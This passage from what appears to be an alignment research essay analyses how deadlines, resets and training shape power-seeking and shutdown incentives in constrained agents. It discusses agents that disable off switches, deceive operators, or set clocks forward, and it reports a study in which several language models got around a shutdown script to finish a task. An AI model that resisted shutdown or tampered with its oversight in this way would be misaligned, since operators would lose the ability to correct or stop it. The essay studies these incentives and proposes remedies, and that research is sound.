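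Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary and ignores the agent's discount factor, but n = T is the natural choice for a task with a deadline. Their other objection still applies, which is that empowerment in its usual form only counts states at the final step and so can't distinguish the restricted loop from the free choice. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version that covers the whole path over T steps and lets the agent respond to what it observes. Like other forms of empowerment, this version doesn't refer to any goal.

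Empowerment and POWER are poor guides to what an agent with a constraint needs. A station that starts with 12 units and uses one per step will have 2 left at a deadline of 10 steps. Since that is the only possible outcome, it has 0 bits of empowerment. If it can also collect either one unit or none from a depot at each step, it can finish with any of 11 amounts from 2 to 12, which gives it about 3.5 bits. Its POWER over final states rises from 1/2 to 11/12. But the station was certain to stay within its constraint even without the depot, so neither increase helps it meet that goal.

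### From random goals to constraints

Many final states can satisfy a constraint equally well, so an agent whose goal is to satisfy one often has no strict preference. Suppose one action leads to shutdown and another leads to a hall from which the agent can reach any of 99 other final states. If only one of the 100 final states is acceptable, and we shuffle which one it is, the goal requires going to the hall in 99% of cases.

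Now suppose 90 of the 100 states are acceptable. In 90% of the shuffled goals, shutdown is acceptable too, and the agent does equally well either way. In the remaining 10%, it must go to the hall. No goal strictly favours shutdown, because the hall always contains an acceptable state. The theorem still holds, since 10% of the goals strictly favour the hall and none strictly favour shutdown, but it doesn't determine what the agent will do in the other 90%.

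How often the agent shuts down depends on how it breaks ties. If it picks at random between the two actions, it shuts down in 45% of all cases. If it picks at random among the acceptable final states, as Turner's satisficer does, it shuts down in 1%. An agent with even a slight preference for stopping would shut down in 90%.

Shuffling also produces goals that nobody would set, such as keeping a stock at exactly 3, 17 or 41 units. A more realistic set of goals might include only lower limits. Suppose the station starts with 12 units and its stock must never fall below c, where c is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 12. If the station sits idle, it finishes with 12 − T units and meets the limit only if c is no higher than that. With the depot, it can keep its stock at 12 and meet every limit.

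For a deadline of T steps, with T up to 12, the depot is therefore necessary for exactly T of the 13 possible limits, which means 1 limit at one step, 5 at five steps and 12 at twelve. Access to the depot is not harmful under any of the limits, because the station can always leave it alone. So at each of these deadlines, having the depot is strictly better for more of the goals than not having it, but the share of goals that require it falls in proportion as the deadline gets shorter.

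### Agents with an end built in

Tarsney proves results for finite decision trees, in which the agent makes a limited number of choices and cares only about the final outcome. Each strategy gives a lottery, a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. In the simplest sense, one option gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. An agent with random goals is then strictly more likely to choose the more powerful option, because some goals strictly favour the additional lottery and none favours having fewer lotteries. The proof works for any finite number of steps, so a bounded horizon alone doesn't remove the tendency to choose more powerful options.

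A stronger result is that the agent will almost certainly choose the more powerful option if that option can improve on every lottery of the other in every direction. This requires each lottery without the added power to leave some chance of every outcome. A station that is certain to succeed doesn't meet this condition, because it has no chance of failure. If storms make failure always possible and extra resources improve the odds in every direction, a station that maximises its chance of success will always choose them, however close the deadline is.

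An agent that is already likely to succeed would risk little for more resources. A station with a 99.9% chance of success could gain at most 0.1 percentage points from absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so it would accept at most a 0.1% risk of failure in exchange for that power. Tarsney thinks that agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power would usually find it tempting, but makes an exception for those whose prospects are already very good. An agent with a modest constraint, a sufficient reserve and a short deadline probably falls under that exception.

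He also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving about 8% for each of the others. An agent that objects to only one outcome prefers the first option, because it can then avoid that outcome for certain. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome instead of the 11% it would have under the first. Many constraint goals resemble those of the agent that objects to one outcome, because most outcomes satisfy them. Agents with such goals would mainly want the power to prevent a few failures, and may have no use for the power to bring about some rare outcome.

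### Disputes over random goals

Thorstad's most general objection is that counting shuffled goals doesn't show what a particular agent wants. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a mathematically valid goal, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had it. Similarly, designers choose a constraint and train a system to follow it, so the system's goal is far from random.

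Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they warn that avoiding goals with bad incentives may still be hard. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theory to many non-optimal decision procedures, provided that changing their parameters can redirect them towards different outcomes. Turner argues that useful training processes often have this property. This makes the range of possible goals more relevant, but it doesn't establish which goals training will produce.

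Thorstad's second objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can never leave this network. If the network is big enough, the counting argument implies that most goals favour entering it, so designers could avoid the danger by adding such states to every environment. If a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, counting states isn't a reliable way to predict behaviour.

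One possible reply is to count only differences that plausible goals depend on. If an agent's rewards depend on how much energy it has and whether its task is finished, a million sheep-counting states with the same energy and task status count as one. This answers the Dreamland objection, but the theorem then needs an assumption about agents' goals. For an agent that only has to keep 12 units from running out by step 10, every final stock of zero or more might also count as one state.

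His third objection is that avoiding shutdown and keeping options open fall far short of disempowering humanity. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also finds that agents with random desires have certain biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance. But Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also warns that some definitions of power make it useful by definition. Tarsney accepts that his simplest results are elementary, but replies that they still have consequences, because an agent that strictly prefers more power may give something up or take a risk to get it.

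## How the deadline itself shapes behaviour

A deadline limits the resources an agent can gather and changes how it treats those it already has. If the goal ends at step T, any resources left at that point are worth nothing to the agent.

Suppose the station can also send messages, each of which uses one unit, and that among plans that keep it within its limit, it prefers those with more messages. With 12 units and a deadline of 10, it sends two messages, finishes with no units left, and breaks the limit one step later. Now suppose the station also has a working solar panel that yields 2 units per step and can be scrapped for 3. With two steps left, it does better to keep the panel running, but with one step left, it scraps the panel and sends one more message. It ends with no units and no panel, although it could have run forever by keeping the panel.

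Planners call it an end effect when an agent uses up its resources because nothing after its deadline counts. The driver who coasts towards the wall because only the next two seconds count makes the same choice, but uses up distance instead of supplies. If the station's goal did not involve messages, it would allow the station to run itself down but not require it. An agent with a firm deadline has no reason to hold on to resources at the end, which is partly reassuring if the worry is hoarding, but is a problem for anyone who still relies on the station at step T + 1.

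### Plans that end too soon

The same fault occurs in controllers whose task has no deadline. In model predictive control, a controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first action, observes the new state and plans again. The last step of each plan acts as a deadline. If the plan doesn't account for what happens after that step, the controller can reach a state where it has no permitted action left.

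*Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) gives an example in which a controller must keep an object moving along a line between −10 and 10. The object starts at about 7.3, heading for the upper limit at a speed of 10, which carries it half a unit per step. The controller can change the speed by at most 1 per step and plans five steps ahead. Braking at full strength takes ten steps and stops the object almost exactly at the limit, so the controller needs to brake fully from the start. But it penalises effort, and gentler braking violates no constraint within the five steps it considers, so it brakes too gently. Its first five plans all satisfy the constraints, but the fifth ends on the edge of the permitted region. At the next step the program finds no admissible plan and stops with an error.

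A controller has recursive feasibility if having an admissible plan now ensures that it will have one at every later step. Designers usually secure this by requiring every plan to end in a chosen set of states, called the terminal set. This set must be control-invariant, meaning that the system can stay inside it indefinitely. The controller can then always reuse its last plan by dropping the action it has just carried out and adding one at the end that keeps the system inside the terminal set. The new plan may not be the best, but it is admissible. When Fink adds such a set to the example, the controller brakes at full strength from the start and the object stays within its limits.

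The argument assumes that the model is accurate and that nothing disturbs the system. Terminal sets can also be as hard to compute as viability kernels. A long enough lookahead would also work, but *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) notes that designers generally can't know how long is enough. They can instead require every plan to end at rest, which is easy to specify but may drastically reduce the range of states the controller can handle. La Rocca and colleagues point out that the terminal set doesn't have to be the whole viability kernel and can be any sufficiently large control-invariant set.

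Some controllers replace the terminal set with a heavier penalty on the end of the plan. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) studies plans with a main part of N steps and an extra tail. Each step is penalised for effort and distance from a target, and penalties in the tail count several times over. The main part is not required to end near the target. But if the best plan's main part ends far away, the plan was never near the target earlier either, because staying near it would have given a lower total penalty. The plan has therefore incurred at least some minimum penalty at each of the N steps, plus the heavily weighted penalties in the tail. Whenever the best plan's total penalty is lower than this sum, its main part must end near the target.

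Perez and colleagues prove that, with a large enough weight, this guarantee covers every state from which the controller could reach a chosen neighbourhood of the target within N steps. Penalising the final state means the designer doesn't have to work out a terminal set in advance. It doesn't reduce what the system needs to reach that neighbourhood, since the guarantee covers only states from which it can do so in time.

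### What a good ending requires

The obvious remedy for end effects in a bounded task is a terminal condition that requires the agent to finish in a state from which it could stay in K forever. This condition also undoes much of what the deadline did to limit acquisition.

Fink notes that if the terminal set is the largest control-invariant set, then the set of workable starting states is that same set, whatever the deadline. An agent that can reach a state in this set without leaving K can then stay in K forever, so its starting state already belongs to the set.

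A weaker condition is that the agent must finish in a state from which it could last r more steps. This is the same as setting the deadline r steps later, because the backward recursion starts from V_r instead of K and reaches V_(T+r) after T rounds. The table gives the smallest workable starting stock for the station that can build a solar panel for 6 units.

| Condition on the final state | Deadline 1 | Deadline 5 | Deadline 8 | Deadline 20 |
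|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Could last 3 more steps | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Could last forever | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Requiring the station to finish in a lastingly safe state changes what it has to do as well as what it needs at the start. With a deadline of 5, a station that starts with 8 to 12 units has to begin building a panel before the deadline, because idling until then would leave it with at most 7. A station that starts with 13 can idle for all five steps and still have the 8 units it needs to build a panel later. A station with no way to build a panel cannot meet the condition, however many units it has.

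The severity of the trade-off depends on whether the system has a state it can stay in indefinitely without violating its constraints. With a three-second deadline, the car at 20 m/s needs only 2.5 m more to finish in a state from which it can still stop in time. The bare station has no state it can stay in indefinitely, so no stock is enough.

The wording of a terminal condition also affects behaviour. If the station is rewarded for every unit left in the tank, it tries to finish with as much as possible, and for most of a long task it follows the turnpike, the path of fastest growth. With a fixed requirement, such as 3 units for the next shift, it has no reason to leave a fourth. In *A Resource-Aware Approach to Self-Triggered Model Predictive Control* (2019), every plan must end with the controlled process at its target and a resource level of zero or more. Ending with an empty store is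 sustainable only if holding the process at its target uses no more of the resource than comes in.

### Being switched off before the deadline

So far the agent has always run until T. People may want to stop it earlier, and whether the agent has a reason to object depends on how K applies to an agent that is off.

Suppose K only requires a stock of zero or more, and a station that is switched off uses nothing, so being off is a rest state. A station with 8 units and a deadline of 10 can then succeed by switching itself off at once, without building or collecting anything. If storms make running risky but cannot drain a station that is off, a station that maximises its chance of success shuts down at the first step, which keeps it safe but makes it useless.

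Designers will usually want the station to run, so they will include operation in K. Switching it off at step 6 of 10 is then a failure, just as an empty tank would be. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) analyses goals of this kind, which the agent can achieve only if it keeps operating, with its objective unchanged, from time 0 to T. If people might interrupt the agent during that period, and it treats interruption as pure loss, its expected success falls by the probability of interruption times the loss. Anything that makes people less likely to intervene is then useful to it. Clark concedes that this claim is nearly true by definition once all its conditions are stated, so the main question is when those conditions hold.

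The size of this incentive is easy to calculate for a task with a deadline. Suppose that at each step, the operators have a 1% chance of switching the station off for reasons unrelated to its task, and that it would otherwise be certain to succeed.

| Steps left before the deadline | Chance of interruption |
|---|---|
| 100 | 63% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 0 | 0% |

A station that maximises its chance of success would accept a risk of failure of up to 9.6% in order to disable the switch at the start of a ten-step task, and up to 1% at the last step. Clark's derivation counts losses only up to the deadline T, which implies that the station has no reason to stay on afterwards. The station also has less to gain by staying on when the task is shorter. If persuading or deceiving the operators takes a fixed amount of effort, it isn't worthwhile when the task is short enough. But the incentive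 lasts until the deadline, and it applies to mild tactics as well as drastic ones. For example, a station could make itself inconvenient to switch off during its shift without harming anybody.

The condition about pure loss can easily fail. Clark points out that an agent that is certain of its goal may still value oversight because it expects people to catch its mistakes. If the station sometimes misreads its gauge and the operators intervene mainly when it does, their interventions may raise its chance of success.

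Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a related point in reply to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The theorem states conditions under which an agent reliably prevents people from pressing a shutdown button whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if the button isn't pressed. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may lead to something very bad, and that an agent that cares about human preferences also has reason to honour the request as such. This seems right for an agent with broad values, but an agent that cared only about K would respond only to evidence about K. Being told that the station's exhaust was poisoning a river would give it no reason to stop, unless the designers had included the river in the constraint.

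Experiments on language models suggest that instructions strongly affect whether a model avoids shutdown to finish a task. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems, a bounded task that requires the model to keep running until the last problem. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all since superseded, managed to continue in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad adds that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to shut down.

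He finds the high initial rates unsurprising because nothing told the models that shutdown was more than an interruption to their work. The results fit that explanation better than they fit a drive to survive. They are also consistent with a model treating finishing the list as its goal and shutdown as an obstacle, which is the incentive Clark describes. A single task with no harm at stake cannot establish how models behave when much depends on their stopping.

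### Moving the deadline

An agent may also be able to shift the deadline itself, by asking for an extension or tampering with a schedule. Suppose the station faces a 1% chance at each step of an unpreventable accident that breaks its limit. If it earns one point for having stayed in K until the deadline, whenever that falls, its chance of the point is 90% with a deadline of 10 and 82% with a deadline of 20, so it prefers the earlier deadline. If, under the same limits and dangers, it instead earns one point for each step it spends in K, it expects about 9.5 points by step 10 and 18 by step 20, so it has a reason to postpone the deadline. A goal that names a fixed step, such as step 10, gives no reason to move the official deadline.

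Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes removing this interest in the length of the run by training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent may strongly prefer one ten-step trajectory to another, but it has no preference between a ten-step trajectory and a twenty-step one, however good or bad either is. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so having no preference means choosing between the two at random.

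An agent that picked at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would hardly be safe. Thornley argues that a capable agent never faces quite that choice. Whatever it does, it should assign some probability to every run length, so its actions only shift probability from one length to another. He also expects that a competent agent with no preference between certain outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, someone who doesn't mind which flavour of ice cream a spinning wheel selects won't bribe the shopkeeper to bias it. From these premises Thornley proves a property he calls Neutrality, which roughly means that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between run lengths.

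His main example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip in the first step and has a 10% chance of a second step, in which it makes 2 more. If it resists, it makes none in the first step but has a 90% chance of a second, in which it makes 2. Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing yields 1.2, so an ordinary maximiser resists. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip rather than 0 in a one-step run, and 3 rather than 2 in a two-step run. Because allowing is better at both lengths, the neutral agent allows shutdown even though its goal is badly misaligned.

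Neutrality limits what an agent will do to prolong its run, but it doesn't limit the resources the agent gathers in case the run is long. Suppose a neutral station starts with 12 units and must stay within its limit for as long as it runs. It succeeds in runs of up to 12 steps whether or not it builds the panel, but in longer runs it succeeds only if it builds. Building is at least as good at every length and better at some, so Neutrality requires the station to build rather than sit idle. If the goal had a fixed deadline of step 10, the station would no longer have this reason to build, because nothing after step 10 would count.

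The designer also has to let a failed run continue to its scheduled end, with the failure on record. If an empty tank ended the run, a run that failed at step 5 and one that lasted until step 10 would have different lengths, so the station would have no preference between them and would not give up anything to keep a reserve.

Thorstad objects that neutrality gives up too much performance, since longer runs are often better because the agent can do more good in them. In his example, a run lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more and brings a second coin within reach. The neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the longer run offers thousands of coins. The objection is strongest for open-ended work. If the task is to stay within limits until a fixed step, a longer run achieves nothing extra. Neutrality can still hurt performance in such a task if an early shutdown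 would ruin it, because the agent will make no sacrifice to prevent a shutdown, whether by the operators or by accident.

*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* tests a training method for this kind of agent. The method lowers the reward for choosing the same run length repeatedly, so the agent learns to vary it. Simulated agents in small grid worlds collected coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. The researchers also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written choices between short and long runs, then gave them 500 new prompts in which one option made a longer run more likely. That option raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length, as resisting does in Thornley's example.

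Training reduced the average probability of choosing this option from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Before training it was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts, and afterwards on almost none. This is a clear change, but the models are still far from never giving something up to influence shutdown. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so was better at every length, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid the subject. Both models are small, and picking from a menu of labelled options is much easier than recognising the same trade-off during real work.

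### A deadline the agent doesn't know

Designers often don't know when a task will end. Suppose the station's task ends with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever the station does. The task lasts 10 steps on average, the same as in the familiar example, but the station needs a very different reserve. An idle station with x units succeeds if the task ends by step x, which has probability 1 − 0.9^x.

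| Starting stock | Known deadline of 10 | Ends with probability 0.1 a step, no panel | Same, with a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Succeeds only with a panel | 57% | 100% |
| 10 | Succeeds | 65% | 100% |
| 20 | Succeeds | 88% | 100% |
| 44 | Succeeds | 99% | 100% |

When the deadline is known, a reserve of 10 units is enough and the panel adds nothing to it. When it is random, the panel improves the chances of every station with enough stock to obtain it. The improvement shrinks from 43 percentage points at 8 units to 12 at 20 units and about 0.003 at 100 units, but it never reaches zero because no finite reserve covers every possible deadline.

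A station with a large stock doesn't have to build a panel right away. With 20 units, it can idle for 12 steps and build when 8 remain, without lowering its chance of success. The task has a 72% chance of ending by then. If building has any drawback, most such stations will never build a panel, although all of them need to be able to.

Random endings also remove the end effect. However long the task has lasted, another 10 steps remain on average, so the station's reserve never stops being useful. A designer who makes the ending random to stop an agent from depleting resources therefore gives that agent much the same need for lasting supplies as one with no deadline.

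A cautious agent plans mainly for the latest possible ending. If the task is equally likely to end at any step from 1 to 19, the average is again 10, but 19 units guarantee success, and a panel adds nothing beyond that. Announcing a firm maximum therefore limits the demand for resources even when the exact end date is uncertain.

### Doubt about the clock

A sensible agent keeps some doubt about any deadline it is given. Thornley's reason for expecting capable agents to give every run length some probability also applies here. An agent that updates its beliefs by conditioning on evidence can never raise a probability from zero. If an agent told that its task ends at step 10 assigned zero probability to an eleventh step, it would still assign zero during that step.

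A little doubt about the deadline is enough to influence a maximiser. Suppose the station has 10 units and believes there is a 1% chance that the deadline is a mistake and the task will never end. Sitting idle succeeds with a probability of 99%, and building the panel raises this to 100%. The panel takes 8 units to build, so the station has to decide by step 2, when its stock falls to 8, but it can't find out whether the deadline was real until step 10. An agent that needs only a 99% chance of success can ignore the doubt. With 18 units, even the maximiser could idle until step 10, see whether the task had ended, and still have enough to build the panel. Giving an agent more at the start may therefore make it less likely to acquire anything later.

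Doubt about the time itself has a milder effect. If the error in the station's clock follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 steps, the station needs 15 units instead of 10 for a 99% chance of lasting until the true deadline. It also has a reason to stay on for a while after its clock shows step 10, since the real step 10 may not have arrived. That reason weakens with time, but it never quite disappears for a maximiser with no better option.

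Designers could avoid this by defining the deadline as the moment when a particular clock shows 10, which would remove the station's uncertainty about what counts as the end. But if the station were rewarded only for lasting until that moment and could reach the clock, it would have an incentive to set the clock forward.

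## How repeated episodes and training lengthen the horizon

Suppose the station's operators give it a series of five-step tasks, and its store carries over from each task to the next. The station begins with 10 units and can build the same 6-unit solar panel as before, which starts to yield after two steps.

| Stock at the end of | Station sits idle | Station builds at once |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 5 | 5 |
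| Task 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Task 3 | Fails at the first step | 15 |

No single task requires the panel. The idle station starts the first task with 10 units and the second with 5, enough for each, but it starts the third with none. By then it is far too late to build the panel, because building it and surviving the wait takes 8 units. The station had to start building by step 2 of the first task, when it still had more units than that task would use. The station that builds immediately also finishes the first task with 5 units, but it has a working panel, and its store grows by one unit at every later step.

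When the store carries over, a series of five-step tasks is effectively one long task. Ten units cover two tasks, so any station that must complete three or more needs the panel.

Repeated episodes lengthen the horizon only if something carries over from one to the next, such as the store or the panel. Something must also favour success in later episodes, either the agent's own goal or a process that keeps some agents and discards others. If the operators removed any panel and reset the store to 10 units before each task, building a panel would not help with later tasks. If the store carried over but the station cared only about the current task, and nobody selected among stations, its goal would permit building a panel in the first task but not require it.

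### A planning window that keeps moving

A controller that replans at every step never gets closer to the end of its plan. Suppose the station's plans always cover the next nine steps. With 10 or 9 units, it can sit idle. At 8 units, idling would break the limit on the ninth step, so the only admissible plan is to build the panel at once. The station builds the panel, drops to zero units two steps later, recovers, and can then run forever.

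With 10 units and a fixed deadline of nine steps, the same station would never need the panel. With a moving window, it still plans no more than nine steps ahead, but it acquires what a station with no deadline would. To keep the task bounded, the designer would have to shorten the window as the deadline approaches, to eight steps, then seven, and so on.

A shorter moving window doesn't help. With a window of eight steps, idling is admissible at 8 units, but at 7 the station gets stuck, as Fink's controller does. The usual remedies, a longer window or a terminal condition, could bring the panel back.

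### What a reset leaves behind

A simulation usually resets everything at the end of an episode, but resets outside simulations are often partial. For example, operators who restart a software agent with an empty memory may leave in place the files it saved, the accounts it opened and the access it obtained.

A partial reset can make lasting equipment more useful. Suppose the operators set the store to 4 units before every task after the first, but leave equipment in place. A station without a panel now fails at the fifth step of the second task, while a station that built one during the first task finishes the second with 9 units. The panel becomes necessary one task earlier than when everything carried over.

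The agent doesn't need memory for this to work, because a working panel benefits a later run whether or not the agent knows who built it. A designer who wants each episode to be self-contained should therefore compare the time an asset takes to recover the resources spent on it with the time until something actually removes the asset. Equipment that takes 40 steps to recover those resources can't do so within a five-step task, but it can produce a net gain over ten such tasks if it survives the resets in between.

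The outside world also persists between episodes in the sealed-room design by Cohen and colleagues, so their argument depends on training or programming actually producing an agent with no interest in later episodes.

### A dilemma against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a short-sighted learning rule is enough to produce short-sighted behaviour. They were concerned about algorithms that improve their scores by changing the data they later receive. For instance, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better, or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. A learner that ignores the future should have no incentive to change its audience.

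Their main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In this version, the agent plays against its own previous move and earns the following rewards.

| Previous move | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it is an investment, like the panel. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. An agent does best to cooperate if its discount factor is above 0.5, and to defect if it is 0. Krueger and colleagues set the factor to 0 throughout, so cooperation meant training had produced an agent that invests in the future.

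The basic learner had one adjustable number, which set its chance of defecting. It used REINFORCE, a standard rule that makes an action more likely after a high reward. Learners trained this way almost never ended up cooperating.

The researchers then added population-based training, a method that trains many learners in parallel and compares them at regular intervals. It replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then makes random changes to settings such as how fast each one learns. The comparison used only each learner's reward on the last step of the interval. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though the rewards had not changed and each learner's own discount factor was still 0. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons both made cooperation more common.

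This happens partly because selection works over a longer period than the learning rule does. A learner that cooperates throughout an interval earns 0 on the last step, while one that defects throughout earns −0.5. The method therefore tends to copy the cooperator, even though neither learner ever took the next step into account.

Cooperation also appeared when the comparison took place after every step, which this explanation doesn't cover. Krueger and colleagues attribute it to the correlation between a learner's current and previous moves. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and that earlier move raises its current reward. Suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5, and the method copies it over another learner. The copy also earns 0.5, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, but the original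 defector now earns −0.5. Soon both defectors earn −0.5 while the others earn 0, and the method replaces the defectors with cooperators.

To separate the two mechanisms, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer learning rule that maximised total reward over an interval. Learners then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, as the first explanation predicts.

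A second test used prediction instead of a game. The learner had to guess two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so its best guess was zero for both. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them removed all variation from the other at the next step. This made the current guess less accurate and the next one easier, and population-based training again led learners to make that tradeoff.

Krueger and colleagues kept these tiny environments simple so that a learner would find any advantage its training favoured. The results show that a discount factor of 0 in the learning rule does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but they do not show how strong the effect would be in a large system. Developers who try several versions of a model and keep the one with the best results over months of use also select over a longer period than any single task, though usually among far fewer candidates.

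Constraints may make this kind of selection easier. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learning rule pushes against cooperation at every step. But in the first task with a steady drain, the station succeeds whether or not it builds, so nothing within the task works against building. Suppose 100 stations each start with 10 units, and 10 of them happen to build right away. All 100 succeed in the first two tasks. In the third, the 90 idle stations fail, and if the operators replace them with copies of the survivors, all 100 stations will be builders. This can happen without anyone rewarding building, even if each station cares only about its current task.

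### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping. It runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. Population-based training ranks learners against one another, so helping a competitor lowers the helper's chance of being copied. In the station example, a builder would have to leave its panel to a rival.

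In both small tests, this reduced far-sighted behaviour to nearly the level seen without population-based training. It worked less well with only 10 learners and a comparison after every step: learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It didn't work in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users became more likely to return if the top article interested them. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict which article a user would choose. Population-based training, which compared 20 learners every 10 steps, made the recommender accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

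The researchers built these shifts into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection can strengthen them. Below 60% accuracy, however, the selected recommenders changed their audiences less than the others did. Context swapping did not noticeably slow or reduce the shifts. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting, because the copies diverge and the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another. Context swapping also needs several similar environments that don't affect one another, which the operator of a single news site or power grid doesn't have.

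### Cooperation with other runs of oneself

The correlation that Krueger and colleagues found can produce cooperation without selection among learners. They also tested Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is from the rewards that followed it. The discount factor was again 0, and the agent chose at random 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up mostly cooperating.

If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would learn to defect. But its previous move usually matches its current one, so much of its experience of cooperating comes from steps after cooperation, and much of its experience of defecting comes from steps after defection. When it switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 once and −0.5 on each step after that, so its estimate for defecting soon drops and it switches back. This result depended on starting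 the agent with an invented memory of a bad reward for defecting and with cooperation as its previous move. Without that setup, it always learned to defect.

A capable agent might reach the same behaviour by reasoning. Suppose an agent cares only about its current reward, can't observe its previous move, and assigns probability p to having made the same move last time as it makes now. If it cooperates, its expected reward is p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−1) = p − 1. If it defects, its expected reward is p × (−0.5) + (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.5 − p. Cooperating has the higher expected reward when p is above 3/4.

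Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. On one view, the agent should defect, because the previous move has already happened and the agent should count only what its choice can still cause. On the other view, the agent should treat its choice as evidence about what an identical agent did in the same position, and act on it. An agent of the second kind could invest for later runs without caring about them. In a series of stations that can't tell which task they are in, each might build because its decision to build is evidence that an earlier run left it a panel. Resetting the agent's memory would not prevent this, and could encourage it by making the runs more alike.

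### Time limits and the value of what comes next

Designers can also train an agent for an unbounded task using only short episodes. Pardo and colleagues did this by bootstrapping, which here means adding the agent's own estimate of the last state's value when a time limit cuts an episode short.

The station gains from building the panel only if the time limit counts as an interruption. Suppose the station trains in five-step episodes, earns one point for each step in K, and has a discount factor of 0.9. If the limit counts as the end of the task, sitting idle and building the panel immediately are both worth about 4.1 points. If it counts as an interruption, the learning rule adds the value of the state at step 5. The station has 5 units at that point either way. Without a panel they last five more steps, but with one the station can continue forever. Idling is then worth about 6.5 points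 and building 10.

To learn this, the station needs to experience what happens when a store runs out, but a five-step episode that always starts with 10 units ends before then. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied states for this reason. An agent can then combine experience from different episodes to learn long-term consequences that no single episode contains.

Their simplest comparison puts two agents in the same grid, which has one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move subtracts one point, and episodes last three steps for both agents. The agent that can observe the remaining time goes to the nearest goal if it can arrive in time, and otherwise stays where it is. The agent that treats the time limit as an interruption heads for the 50-point goal, even from cells more than three steps away.

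To learn to plan around a real deadline, an agent must know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the agent can wait for no reward or jump into a trap. Jumping earns one point, but every later step in the trap subtracts one. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left can't learn this plan, so its best option is to wait for the whole game.

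Time-aware agents can learn to act differently near the end of an episode. In a 300-step task that rewarded distance, a simulated hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit. It would have fallen over afterwards, but the episode ended first.

If an agent can't observe the remaining time, the end of each episode seems random to it. It may then learn to plan as it would with a random deadline, under which lasting supplies always keep some value. Other observations, such as the level of its store, may still reveal the time. Designers who want a deadline to limit what an agent acquires should therefore include the remaining time among its inputs and treat the limit as a true end in training.

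### Goals that reach beyond the episode

Even if training rewards only the current episode, the resulting agent may care about what comes later. Carlsmith calls the period over which training pushes a model to improve results the "incentivized episode". He warns that it may be longer than the unit that designers have in mind, such as a single conversation. For example, selection made the incentivized episode of Krueger's learners longer than the one step their reward covered.

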